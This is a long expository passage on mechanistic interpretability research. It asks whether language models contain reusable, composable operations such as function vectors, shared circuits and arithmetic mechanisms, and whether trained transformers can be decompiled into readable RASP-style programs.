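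Chollet (2023), in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, compares a language model to a database of millions of "vector programs". The idea comes from word2vec, a 2013 system that turned words into vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the result to "king" gave a point close to "queen", so the difference between two word vectors worked as a simple function. Chollet suggests language models contain far more complicated functions of this kind. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" select the program, while the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs.

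In this view, the programs form a continuous space. A slightly different wording, such as "lyrically rephrase this text", selects a nearby program that behaves a little differently. Points between two programs are also programs, though not always useful ones. Chollet offers this only as a mental model. Such a space differs from an ordinary instruction set, which is small and has nothing halfway between "add" and "jump". A database of a million programs could also do a great deal without any of them sharing parts.

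Three tests would help to tell an instruction set from a large collection of habits:

- **Reuse:** the same component does the same job in different tasks.
- **Free arguments:** an operation works on any suitable input, not just on familiar ones.
- **Composition:** knowing what two operations do separately is enough to predict what they do together, in combinations the model has not seen.

A model trained on a single task can't pass the test of reuse, even if researchers can translate it back into a program.

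### Triggering an operation with a vector

A model can often pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, early →", it continues with "late". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model's internal state that represents the task itself:

1. They ran many prompts with examples of one task, such as antonyms, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token.
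2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was. They then put one head's recorded average back in and measured how much the right answer's probability rose.
3. They repeated this for every head and for many tasks, and selected the heads with the largest effect. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of the 448 heads.
4. They added up those heads' average outputs for one task, which gave that task's function vector.

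They then gave the model prompts with no examples and added the vector to its state about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only the inputs that the model could handle when it had ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "The word 'x' means", it gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

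Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector only makes a certain group of words more likely by building new vectors that favoured the same top 100 words as the originals. The imitation antonym vector gave 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capital cities, the imitation reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2%, so much of the effect on that task may come from favouring the names of capitals. Function vectors also had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that they set off a computation in the layers that follow.

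Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, separated the operation from its argument more strictly. They gave a model examples of a task followed by a dummy query, such as "plum →", and saved the model's internal state at the arrow. They then ran the model on a different query with no examples and inserted the saved state. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. With neither examples nor the inserted state, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

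They also inserted the vector for one task into prompts with examples of another:

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Answers that fit the inserted task |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter (a → b) | Uppercase (a → A) | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 95% |

The vector usually overrode the examples, as it would if it worked like the part of a machine instruction that selects the operation. But the tasks were simple, with one-token answers, and each had its own vector. That fits a large database of programs at least as well as a small set of instructions. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which is a less program-like explanation.

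The evidence for Chollet's continuous space is weaker. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task, each from different examples, and found that the vectors clustered by task, with related tasks near one another. A continuous space could have this structure, but so could a set of separate programs. A more direct test would be to give the model a vector halfway between two clusters and see whether it carries out a sensible intermediate task.

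### Parts that different tasks share

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and should continue with "Matthew". In the other, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and should give the pencil's colour.

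Both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and then choose which of several words to copy. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same in both tasks. Some heads detected the repetition, and others, called mover heads, copied the answer. The tasks differed mainly in the step between detection and copying. In the names task, inhibition heads reduced the mover heads' attention to Robert, while in the colours task, a different group of heads gave them information about which object the question referred to.

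The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three colours mentioned. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues made these three heads attend only to the wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

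That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to aim the heads. Redirecting only the three inhibition heads gave better evidence. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the account of the names task. This part of the network therefore does the same job in both tasks when it receives the right input. However, Merullo and colleagues note that another known circuit, which GPT-2 Small uses to continue a date range with a later year, has essentially no overlap with the one for names.

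A more general operation would work on roles rather than particular words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-70B on patterns of arbitrary words. After "lamp cloud lamp" and "fish door fish", the model should complete "king seven" with "king", because the pattern is ABA. It got 95% of such problems right. They describe a mechanism with three stages:

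1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use these marks to predict that an A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up which word is A in the unfinished example and output it. This is a form of dereferencing.

One test used a second prompt with the pattern ABB: "cloud lamp lamp", "door fish fish", then "seven king". The right answer to both prompts is "king", but it is the A word in the ABA prompt and the B word in the ABB prompt. When the researchers copied the output of the relevant heads from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt, the scores shifted towards "seven", which is the answer the rule ABB gives for the ABA prompt's "king seven". The heads must therefore carry information about the role as well as the word.

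Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the right answer's probability close to zero. When the researchers disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to cause a similar drop. The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two importance scores had a correlation of 0.82), so a function vector may sometimes represent a rule about roles.

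The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents this result as evidence of learned variable binding. Yang and colleagues are more cautious because the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular words. They suggest that this remaining information might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. They tested only two closely related rules, using 20 prompts to identify the heads.

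### Is addition one operation or many habits?

Arithmetic is a good place to look for instructions, because "add" has an exact meaning and applies to any two numbers. The most detailed evidence against models having a reusable set of instructions also comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

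When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward neurons in the later half of the network compute the answer. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are important for this. One of them responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the right answer usually gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules like these.

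To check that the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems that fitted the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Plenty of rules applied to the problems the model got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer tended to be slightly weaker than on problems it got right. These mistakes looked unlike those of a faulty algorithm.

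The heuristics don't seem to be left over from an early stage of learning. Pythia-6.9B already relied on them at the earliest training checkpoint where it was good at arithmetic. At that checkpoint and every later one, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. A general algorithm working alongside the heuristics should have kept some of the answers right.

The operators did not share all their important neurons either, as about 45% of those for each operator were important for that operator alone. However, these models treat a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to learn the column-by-column method taught in schools. The researchers also chose the categories of rules themselves, and other categories might have revealed more order.

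Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division of labour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the two partial results are enough to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the textbook method of carrying the 1.

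But the feature for "6 plus 9 ends in 5" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It helps Claude predict the end time of an astronomical observation from its start time and the usual duration. It also helps Claude predict that volume 36 of a journal called *Polymer* appeared in 1995, since the year is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A rule can be very narrow and still have many uses, so reuse alone doesn't make something an instruction. These examples were also selected, and the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

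The strongest evidence for a general "add" instruction is more recent. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers and answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, do the addition in all four tasks.

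The neurons don't add the numbers directly. The model represents a number partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and separate groups of neurons work on different remainders:

| | Divided by 2 | Divided by 5 | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

(A summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes a related account in which numbers lie along a helix, and moving a number's representation along the helix changes the answer.)

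Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether the tasks share an operation. When the prompt is "two months after April", replacing April with October in the model's internal state just before the layer 18 neurons act makes the model answer December. Swaps of a month, weekday, hour or offset gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. They also moved results between tasks. Copying the sum from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months made the model answer February about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave answers of this kind in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month.

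The bag of heuristics and the shared adder are more compatible than they sound. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would call it part of an adder. The successful swaps suggest that such neurons form an organised set, at least for addition. The two studies also made different comparisons. Nikankin and colleagues compared different operations on the same kind of input, whereas Feucht and colleagues compared one operation on different kinds of input. A model could easily reuse more of the same neurons in the second case.

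The case for an adder still has gaps. Feucht and colleagues could also change the month by altering the remainders directly, but only by making them far stronger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the same work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The model also sometimes added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. On month questions that it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the right sum (here 30) still emerged in 63% of the swaps. The model was also surprisingly bad at explicit problems that ask for the remainder after dividing a sum by 12, although it can often find the right month.

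### Combining operations

If function vectors behave like instructions, it might be possible to build a new one from old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks about lists. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", they calculated:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

In principle, subtracting the vector for "copy the first item" from the vector for "give the first country's capital" leaves "give the capital", and adding the vector for "copy the last item" then produces "give the last country's capital". The researchers built vectors for eight tasks this way and tested them in GPT-J with no examples in the prompt. The table also gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, and with a function vector taken directly from examples of the combined task.

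| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Direct vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

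Three of the combined vectors did better than prompting with ten examples, which is hard to explain if the operations can't combine at all. But although the model could form plurals and past tenses very well from examples, the combined vectors still failed on about 70% of the items. A programmer could not have predicted from the separate tasks which combinations would work.

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for operations inside longer reasoning. They asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, to find short round trips through a set of cities, and sorted its internal states into 50 clusters. For example, one cluster appeared when the model picked the nearest city, and another when it compared distances. They used a method based on function vectors to make a vector for each cluster, then added the vector to the model's internal states while it worked.

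The vectors mostly had the expected effects. The one for "nearest neighbour" raised the proportion of routes that always go to the nearest city by 56%, and the one for "generate path" raised the number of different valid routes by 144%. These are the largest effects across several layers and strengths. The vectors also had side effects, unlike a processor's "add" instruction, which doesn't make other operations more likely. For example, "nearest neighbour" more than doubled the number of words about comparing routes.

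Some of the vectors worked in new settings. Lippl and colleagues took vectors for "first node" and "last node" from simple path exercises and added each one while Phi-4 worked on the round-trip problem. Each vector made the model mention the matching end of a route more often, with no clear effect on how often it mentioned the other end. To test composition, they added together the vectors for finding the end of a path and for choosing the larger reward. Llama-3-8B could then find the end point with the larger reward almost as well without examples as it normally could with them. When they repeated this test in Phi-4 and several Qwen models, it worked in some and failed in others.

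Adding vectors may be an unfair test, however, because a computer combines two instructions by running one and passing the result to the other, not by adding their codes. Lindsey and colleagues found a short sequence of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the second step doesn't work equally easily for every input. Alongside these two steps, the model used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

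Small networks trained from scratch can fail to combine operations if nothing forces them to learn each one as a separate unit. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, trained several kinds of network on single operations on sequences, then tested them on pairs of operations. A network that learned from examples in its input scored 100% on the single operations and 13% on the pairs. Another, which represented each program as a point in a continuous space, much as in Chollet's picture, scored 18% on the pairs, or 29% when it could search the space for a better program.

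Macfarlane and colleagues also designed a network that learns its own set of separate operations and runs them one at a time. Its first attempt at a program did no better on the pairs (17%). It did much better when it could also use gradients to search for a better sequence of operations, so having reusable operations was evidently not enough without a way to find the right combination. These networks were far smaller than language models and had seen much less varied data, so their failures don't carry over directly to language models.

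### How the evidence scores

| Evidence | Reuse | Free arguments | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and task vectors | Partial: shared heads, but a vector for each task | Good on simple tasks | Mixed: 6% to 95% |
| GPT-2's copying heads | Good for two tasks, absent in a third | Good for names and colours | Not tested |
| Symbol abstraction heads | Partial: two similar rules | Good, with traces of the particular words | Not tested |
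| Arithmetic heuristics | Partial: about 45% specific to one operator | Poor for single neurons, better together | Not tested |
| Llama's shared adder | Good: four tasks | Good for small numbers | Partial: often fails to convert the sum |
| *AlgoTrace* vectors | Good for some operations | Partial: several settings, with side effects | Mixed: depends on the model |

The evidence that models reuse operations is fairly strong, and the operations often accept new arguments. The evidence is weakest for composition, which matters most because a large collection of habits could pass the other two tests reasonably well. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in these experiments and may combine operations more reliably.

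In a stricter experiment, researchers would find a model's vectors or circuits for, say, ten operations and list all 90 ordered pairs of different operations. They would write down the expected output for each pair before running any, then run each pair by passing the first operation's result to the second instead of adding the vectors. If the model had an instruction set, the predictions should hold for nearly all pairs, including those that rarely occur together in ordinary text.

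## Can a trained transformer be translated back into a program?

Compilers such as Tracr turn a program into transformer weights. Decompiling does the reverse, turning trained weights into a program that a person can read. That program must specify when each operation runs and what it passes on, so even a complete list of the model's operations would not be enough. Whether decompiling can succeed depends on what the network has learned. A network that has learned one general rule may translate into a short program, but one that relies on hundreds of special cases may have no translation that is easier to read than its weights.

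Researchers first tried to tell from networks' outputs whether they had learned general rules, by testing them on inputs longer than any in their training data. A network should succeed on these inputs only if it has learned a rule that covers every length, rather than a collection of special cases.

### Short programs and longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) suggest that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data. They measure length in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP (the L stands for "learnable"). RASP-L has no loops and uses only small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one. It can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving an index, because position encodings that a network has learned for halving on 20 tokens would probably not work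 on 50.

Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer could do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training examples.

Counting meets these conditions. Given "2 5 >", the model should write "2 3 4 5" and stop. To choose the next token, a program looks up the two numbers in the prompt and the last token written. If that token is ">", the program outputs the first number. If it equals the second number, the program stops. Otherwise, it adds 1 and outputs the result. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly at length 100. When all training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all, presumably because a simpler rule, such as stopping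 after a fixed number of tokens, also fitted the data.

Parity does not meet the conditions, because going through the bits one at a time requires a loop and adding them up produces sums larger than any in training. The models did no better than guessing on rows at least 5 tokens longer than those in training. They generalised on the four tasks with short programs (counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token, and copying strings without repeated tokens) but not on the three without (parity, addition, and copying strings with repeats).

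The conjecture also helped Zhou and colleagues change how well models performed. For parity, they put a label before each bit and had the model write the running parity after each 1, so that "a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0" led to "+ c − d +". Each step then only requires finding the next 1 and flipping the sign. Every model trained on rows of up to 40 bits was perfect at 50. For the task of finding the most frequent token, they tried written steps that look natural to people but have no short RASP-L program, and these made the models less accurate.

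Another experiment compared RASP-L with a different measure of simplicity. A transformer was trained to detect whether 20 bits were all 1s, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. A theory based on the simplest polynomial predicts that the model will ignore those five bits, while the shortest RASP-L program searches all 20 bits for a 0. The trained transformer was right in 100% of tests with a 0 among the last five bits, as the RASP-L program would be.

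Zhou and colleagues describe the conjecture as a prediction about behaviour and do not claim that the weights resemble a compiled program. The conjecture is hard to refute because nobody has a practical way to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits a set of training data. A supporter can therefore blame almost any failure on data that wasn't varied enough.

A trained transformer may be hard to translate back into a program even when a short program solves its task. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, or to swap the two letters. Each task takes one line of RASP, yet models trained only on strings of 31 to 40 letters failed as soon as the strings got longer. Their outputs ended too early, though the letters they did produce were mostly right.

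The range of training lengths was narrow enough for a model to learn when answers usually end, which breaks the third condition. The one-line programs also change every letter at once, whereas these models wrote their answers letter by letter and had to keep finding their place in a string full of repeats. Zhou and colleagues had already classed that kind of copying as hard. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that a task can be simple in one version of RASP and difficult in another.

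### A proof for an idealised learner

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in which an idealised procedure replaces real training. For each length n, the procedure starts with transformers that can read up to n tokens, keeps those that are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one whose complexity is close to the minimum. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision and size of the weights, and how strongly distant positions attend to each other.

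Suppose a single algorithm solves the task at every length and uses positions only in repeating patterns or to find nearby tokens. Then, by the theorem, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough. Roughly, this is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and longer training inputs eventually rule out each wrong one.

To show which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP, the counting language described earlier, with operations on positions. In their experiments, transformers generalised on the tasks that have a program in this language and not on the others. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that the theory distinguishes between tasks even when transformers could in principle express all of them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026)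 reports that a related language, C\*-RASP, gives a similar guarantee when the vocabulary grows too. However, real training doesn't follow the idealised procedure.

The theory can also distinguish tasks that look almost the same. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which regular languages (the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) have a C-RASP program, and found an efficient way to check. One of their examples compares strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa with strings made of the blocks ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters performed very differently on the two languages when tested on strings of up to 150.

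The explanation lies in the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In the first language, this difference goes above zero during ab and below zero during bbaa, so a program that counts can tell which block it is in. In the second language, it goes above zero during both blocks, so the program can't tell them apart this way.

### Training a network that is already a program

Instead of predicting what an ordinary network will learn, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained networks that can only learn readable programs. They restricted each part of the transformer:

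- **Residual stream:** As in Tracr, each variable has its own dimensions. At the start there are two variables, the token and its position.
- **Attention heads:** A head reads one variable as the key, one as the query and one as the value. For each value of the query, it learns a single matching value of the key. It then copies from the nearest match, or from the start of the text if there is none. Separate heads count matches instead of copying.
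- **Feed-forward layers:** Each one is a lookup table that turns a few variables into one new variable.

These choices are all-or-nothing, but training makes small adjustments. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained probabilities for each choice, so a head might at first read a mixture of two variables. They gradually lowered a setting called the temperature to push each mixture towards a single option. At the end, they kept the most likely options and automatically converted the network into a Python program that computes exactly the same function. Programmers can examine this program with an ordinary debugger.

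One such program learned a simple kind of dereferencing. Its input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the answer is the number that followed that letter earlier, so "a1b2b2a" should give 1. The first head copies each token to the next position. The second head finds a number whose position holds a copy of the final letter. The program got every test example right.

The learned programs were more than 99% accurate on five of the seven tasks from the original RASP paper. They were 98.4% accurate on the double histogram and 75.7% accurate on listing tokens in order of frequency. These were small versions of the tasks, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. Accuracy fell as the inputs and vocabulary grew, and in the hardest setting the programs were over 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers. The main problem seems to be training, because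 for many tasks Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program by hand under the same restrictions.

The method also worked on real text. A learned program that labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news articles scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms. An ordinary transformer scored 70.5, and a baseline that gave each word its most common label scored 66.2.

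A program can be readable line by line and still be hard to understand as a whole. One program for sorting took about 300 lines of Python, not counting its table of output weights. In the first layer, one of its heads attends to a 1 when filling early places in the answer and to a 4 when filling later ones. This rule of thumb is useful for short lists, but most people wouldn't call it a sorting algorithm.

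### What the accuracy scores miss

Friedman and colleagues scored their programs token by token. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, also counted how often the whole answer was right. They trained programs on nine tasks and reported the best program for each, including these:

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
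| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the perfect histogram score was misleading. Given seven 4s in a row, the program returned a count of 6 instead of 7. Lee and colleagues read the code and found that it counted all seven correctly but could not output 7, because the training data had never required that answer. Random tests easily miss this error, since only 6 of the 279,936 possible rows of seven symbols repeat one symbol throughout.

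When tested on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven symbols, another program with the same design got 42 wrong. Each of these had a symbol that occurred six or seven times. The missing output can't explain the errors on symbols that occurred six times, because the program could output 6. After retraining with more examples of high counts, five networks with different random starting points got every input right. This proves that they are correct for inputs of up to seven symbols, but doesn't show whether they are correct for longer ones.

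Reading the code was less helpful for ranking by frequency. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have output 4, 3, 1 but gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to the step that used the count of 4s. Without that count, the correct answer for second place, 3, scored 15.9 and 4 scored 15.8. The count was correct, but it lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. This explains the mistake on one input but doesn't reveal a ranking algorithm. The retrained version gave 4, 1, 1 for the same input, again because it misused a correct count.

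Converting mixtures to single choices can also greatly reduce accuracy. Partway through training on addition, one network got 90.5% of whole answers right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way, without the earlier restrictions. They then translated the finished networks into a new dialect, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), which uses the same soft attention as a real transformer and so allows an exact translation.

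The translation starts from the fact that each position's vector is at first the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention head compares two such vectors, so its score splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. For the first of these, let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and let Q and K be the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying them gives a single table:

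A = EᵀQᵀKE

The table has one row for each possible query token and one column for each possible key token, so the network's hidden dimensions no longer appear in it. Large numbers along the diagonal, for example, mean that the head attends to earlier copies of the current token.

Repeating this through the layers creates a separate variable for every path information can take. A one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines of code, but a four-layer network with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616 lines. The translation must also replace normalisation, whose scale depends on each vector, with a fixed rescaling, and it fails if this changes the network's answers too much.

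Huang and colleagues then shorten the program in three steps:

1. They give every connection a gate, and replace whatever passes through a closed gate with a constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. It starts with whole components and later moves on to single paths, so the full program never has to be written out.
2. They try to replace each feed-forward operation with a known function, such as "keep only the largest entry".
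3. They try to replace each table with a simple rule, such as "key equals query" or "key is one position before query". Where no rule fits, they make the table as sparse as they can and leave a person to interpret it.

They call the program faithful if it matches the original network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position on which the network was trained, including where the network is wrong.

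For finding the most frequent token in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line networks both shrank to the same three-line program. It calculates each token's share of the string so far, uses the shares as scores, and picks the token with the highest score. Many other programs were less readable. Across all the recovered programs, known rules replaced only 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the feed-forward operations. The rest still contained learned numbers or functions that a person would have to interpret.

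### A recovered program, line by line

One network learned which symbols can come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The recovered program has four lines, shown here in simplified notation:

```
shares = average(token)
scores = rules(shares)
logits = scores
output = sigmoid(logits)
```

Line 1 averages over every position so far, which gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the token that marks the start.

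Line 2 is a feed-forward operation that turns the proportions into a score for each possible next symbol. By looking at its outputs on sample inputs, Huang and colleagues found that it applies three rules:

- An opening bracket can follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of the start token.
- A closing bracket can follow if there are more opening brackets than closing ones.
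- The string can end if the two shares are equal.

The first rule works because there is only ever one start token, so comparing the shares amounts to comparing the depth with 4.

Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged. In line 4, the sigmoid function turns each score into a separate yes or no, since several symbols may be allowed at once.

| String so far | Start token | Opening | Closing | What can follow |
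|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Opening or closing bracket |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Closing bracket only |
| (()) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | Opening bracket or end |

The earlier experiments showed that a network's answers depended on bracket depth, but not how the network computed it. This program describes the whole computation. Like the C-RASP program for brackets, it recounts everything at each position rather than keeping a stack.

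Another program copies strings that have no repeated tokens. It first labels each position with the preceding token. To continue the copy, it finds the position labeled with the token it just wrote and outputs the token there. Every operation in this program was a known rule, and the lookup is the same one that Friedman and colleagues' program learned for letters and numbers.

### When decompiling fails

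Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best:

| | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Researchers who recovered programs from trained transformers concluded that networks which generalise often contain a short program, and that networks which don't generalise probably don't contain one. The recovered programs are good evidence for the first conclusion. The evidence for the second is weaker, partly because a program had to match the network on long inputs too. On those inputs, a network that fails to generalise may give erratic answers that no short program could reproduce.

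They partly dealt with this by taking six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and requiring the program to match the network only on the short inputs. Three of the six could then be decompiled, but the resulting programs did not match the networks on longer inputs, so they could not explain the errors there. The other three still could not be decompiled, so their internal computation was apparently complicated even where their answers were right.

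Decompilation can also fail because of a limitation of the method. The method produced similar programs from networks trained on brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep. The network trained on depths up to 3 was 100% accurate on long inputs but stopped working properly with fixed rescaling. It may have used much the same program in a form the method couldn't handle.

Another network got 100% of the long strings right but could not be decompiled. Its task was to recognise the language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, which is like remembering the latest value of a variable while ignoring other text. C-RASP can't express this language, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* uses the theory to explain why transformers keep making occasional mistakes on such tasks. Huang and colleagues had not included especially hard cases in their test, so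 the failed decompilation may have revealed an error that their strings did not trigger.

### Is it the right program?

Many programs can give the same answers, so correct answers alone can't show which one a network uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, and two look for duplicates by counting.

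Decompiling has an advantage here because it derives the program from the network's own weights rather than from a guess about what would produce its answers. But the gates, constants and replacement functions are all trained to preserve the outputs. If a network has two routes to the same answer, one may be enough to reach the 90% threshold, and the method could delete the other. For Wu and colleagues' small network, a program without the first-line shortcut might pass the test but misdescribe how the network finds answers on that line. The threshold is also far too loose to catch rare errors like those in the histogram program, which was wrong on 42 of 335,922 inputs.

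Huang and colleagues checked how much the results varied. They shortened 21 networks several times with different settings, and for 10 of them every faithful version was the same program. They also trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of eight tasks, including these:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
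| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last row and the one for copying backwards include networks that could be decompiled but did not generalise, so being decompilable does not guarantee that a network generalises. Separately trained networks may learn different methods for the same task, so getting different programs from them isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, for strings without repeated pairs, one program uses a feed-forward operation to combine each token with its neighbours, while another uses only attention.

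Sun and Toneva's method can test whether two networks use the same procedure without first working out what that procedure is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its answers, then check whether a network's internal states are more like those of its own variants than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the two networks, and a score near 0 means it nearly always can.

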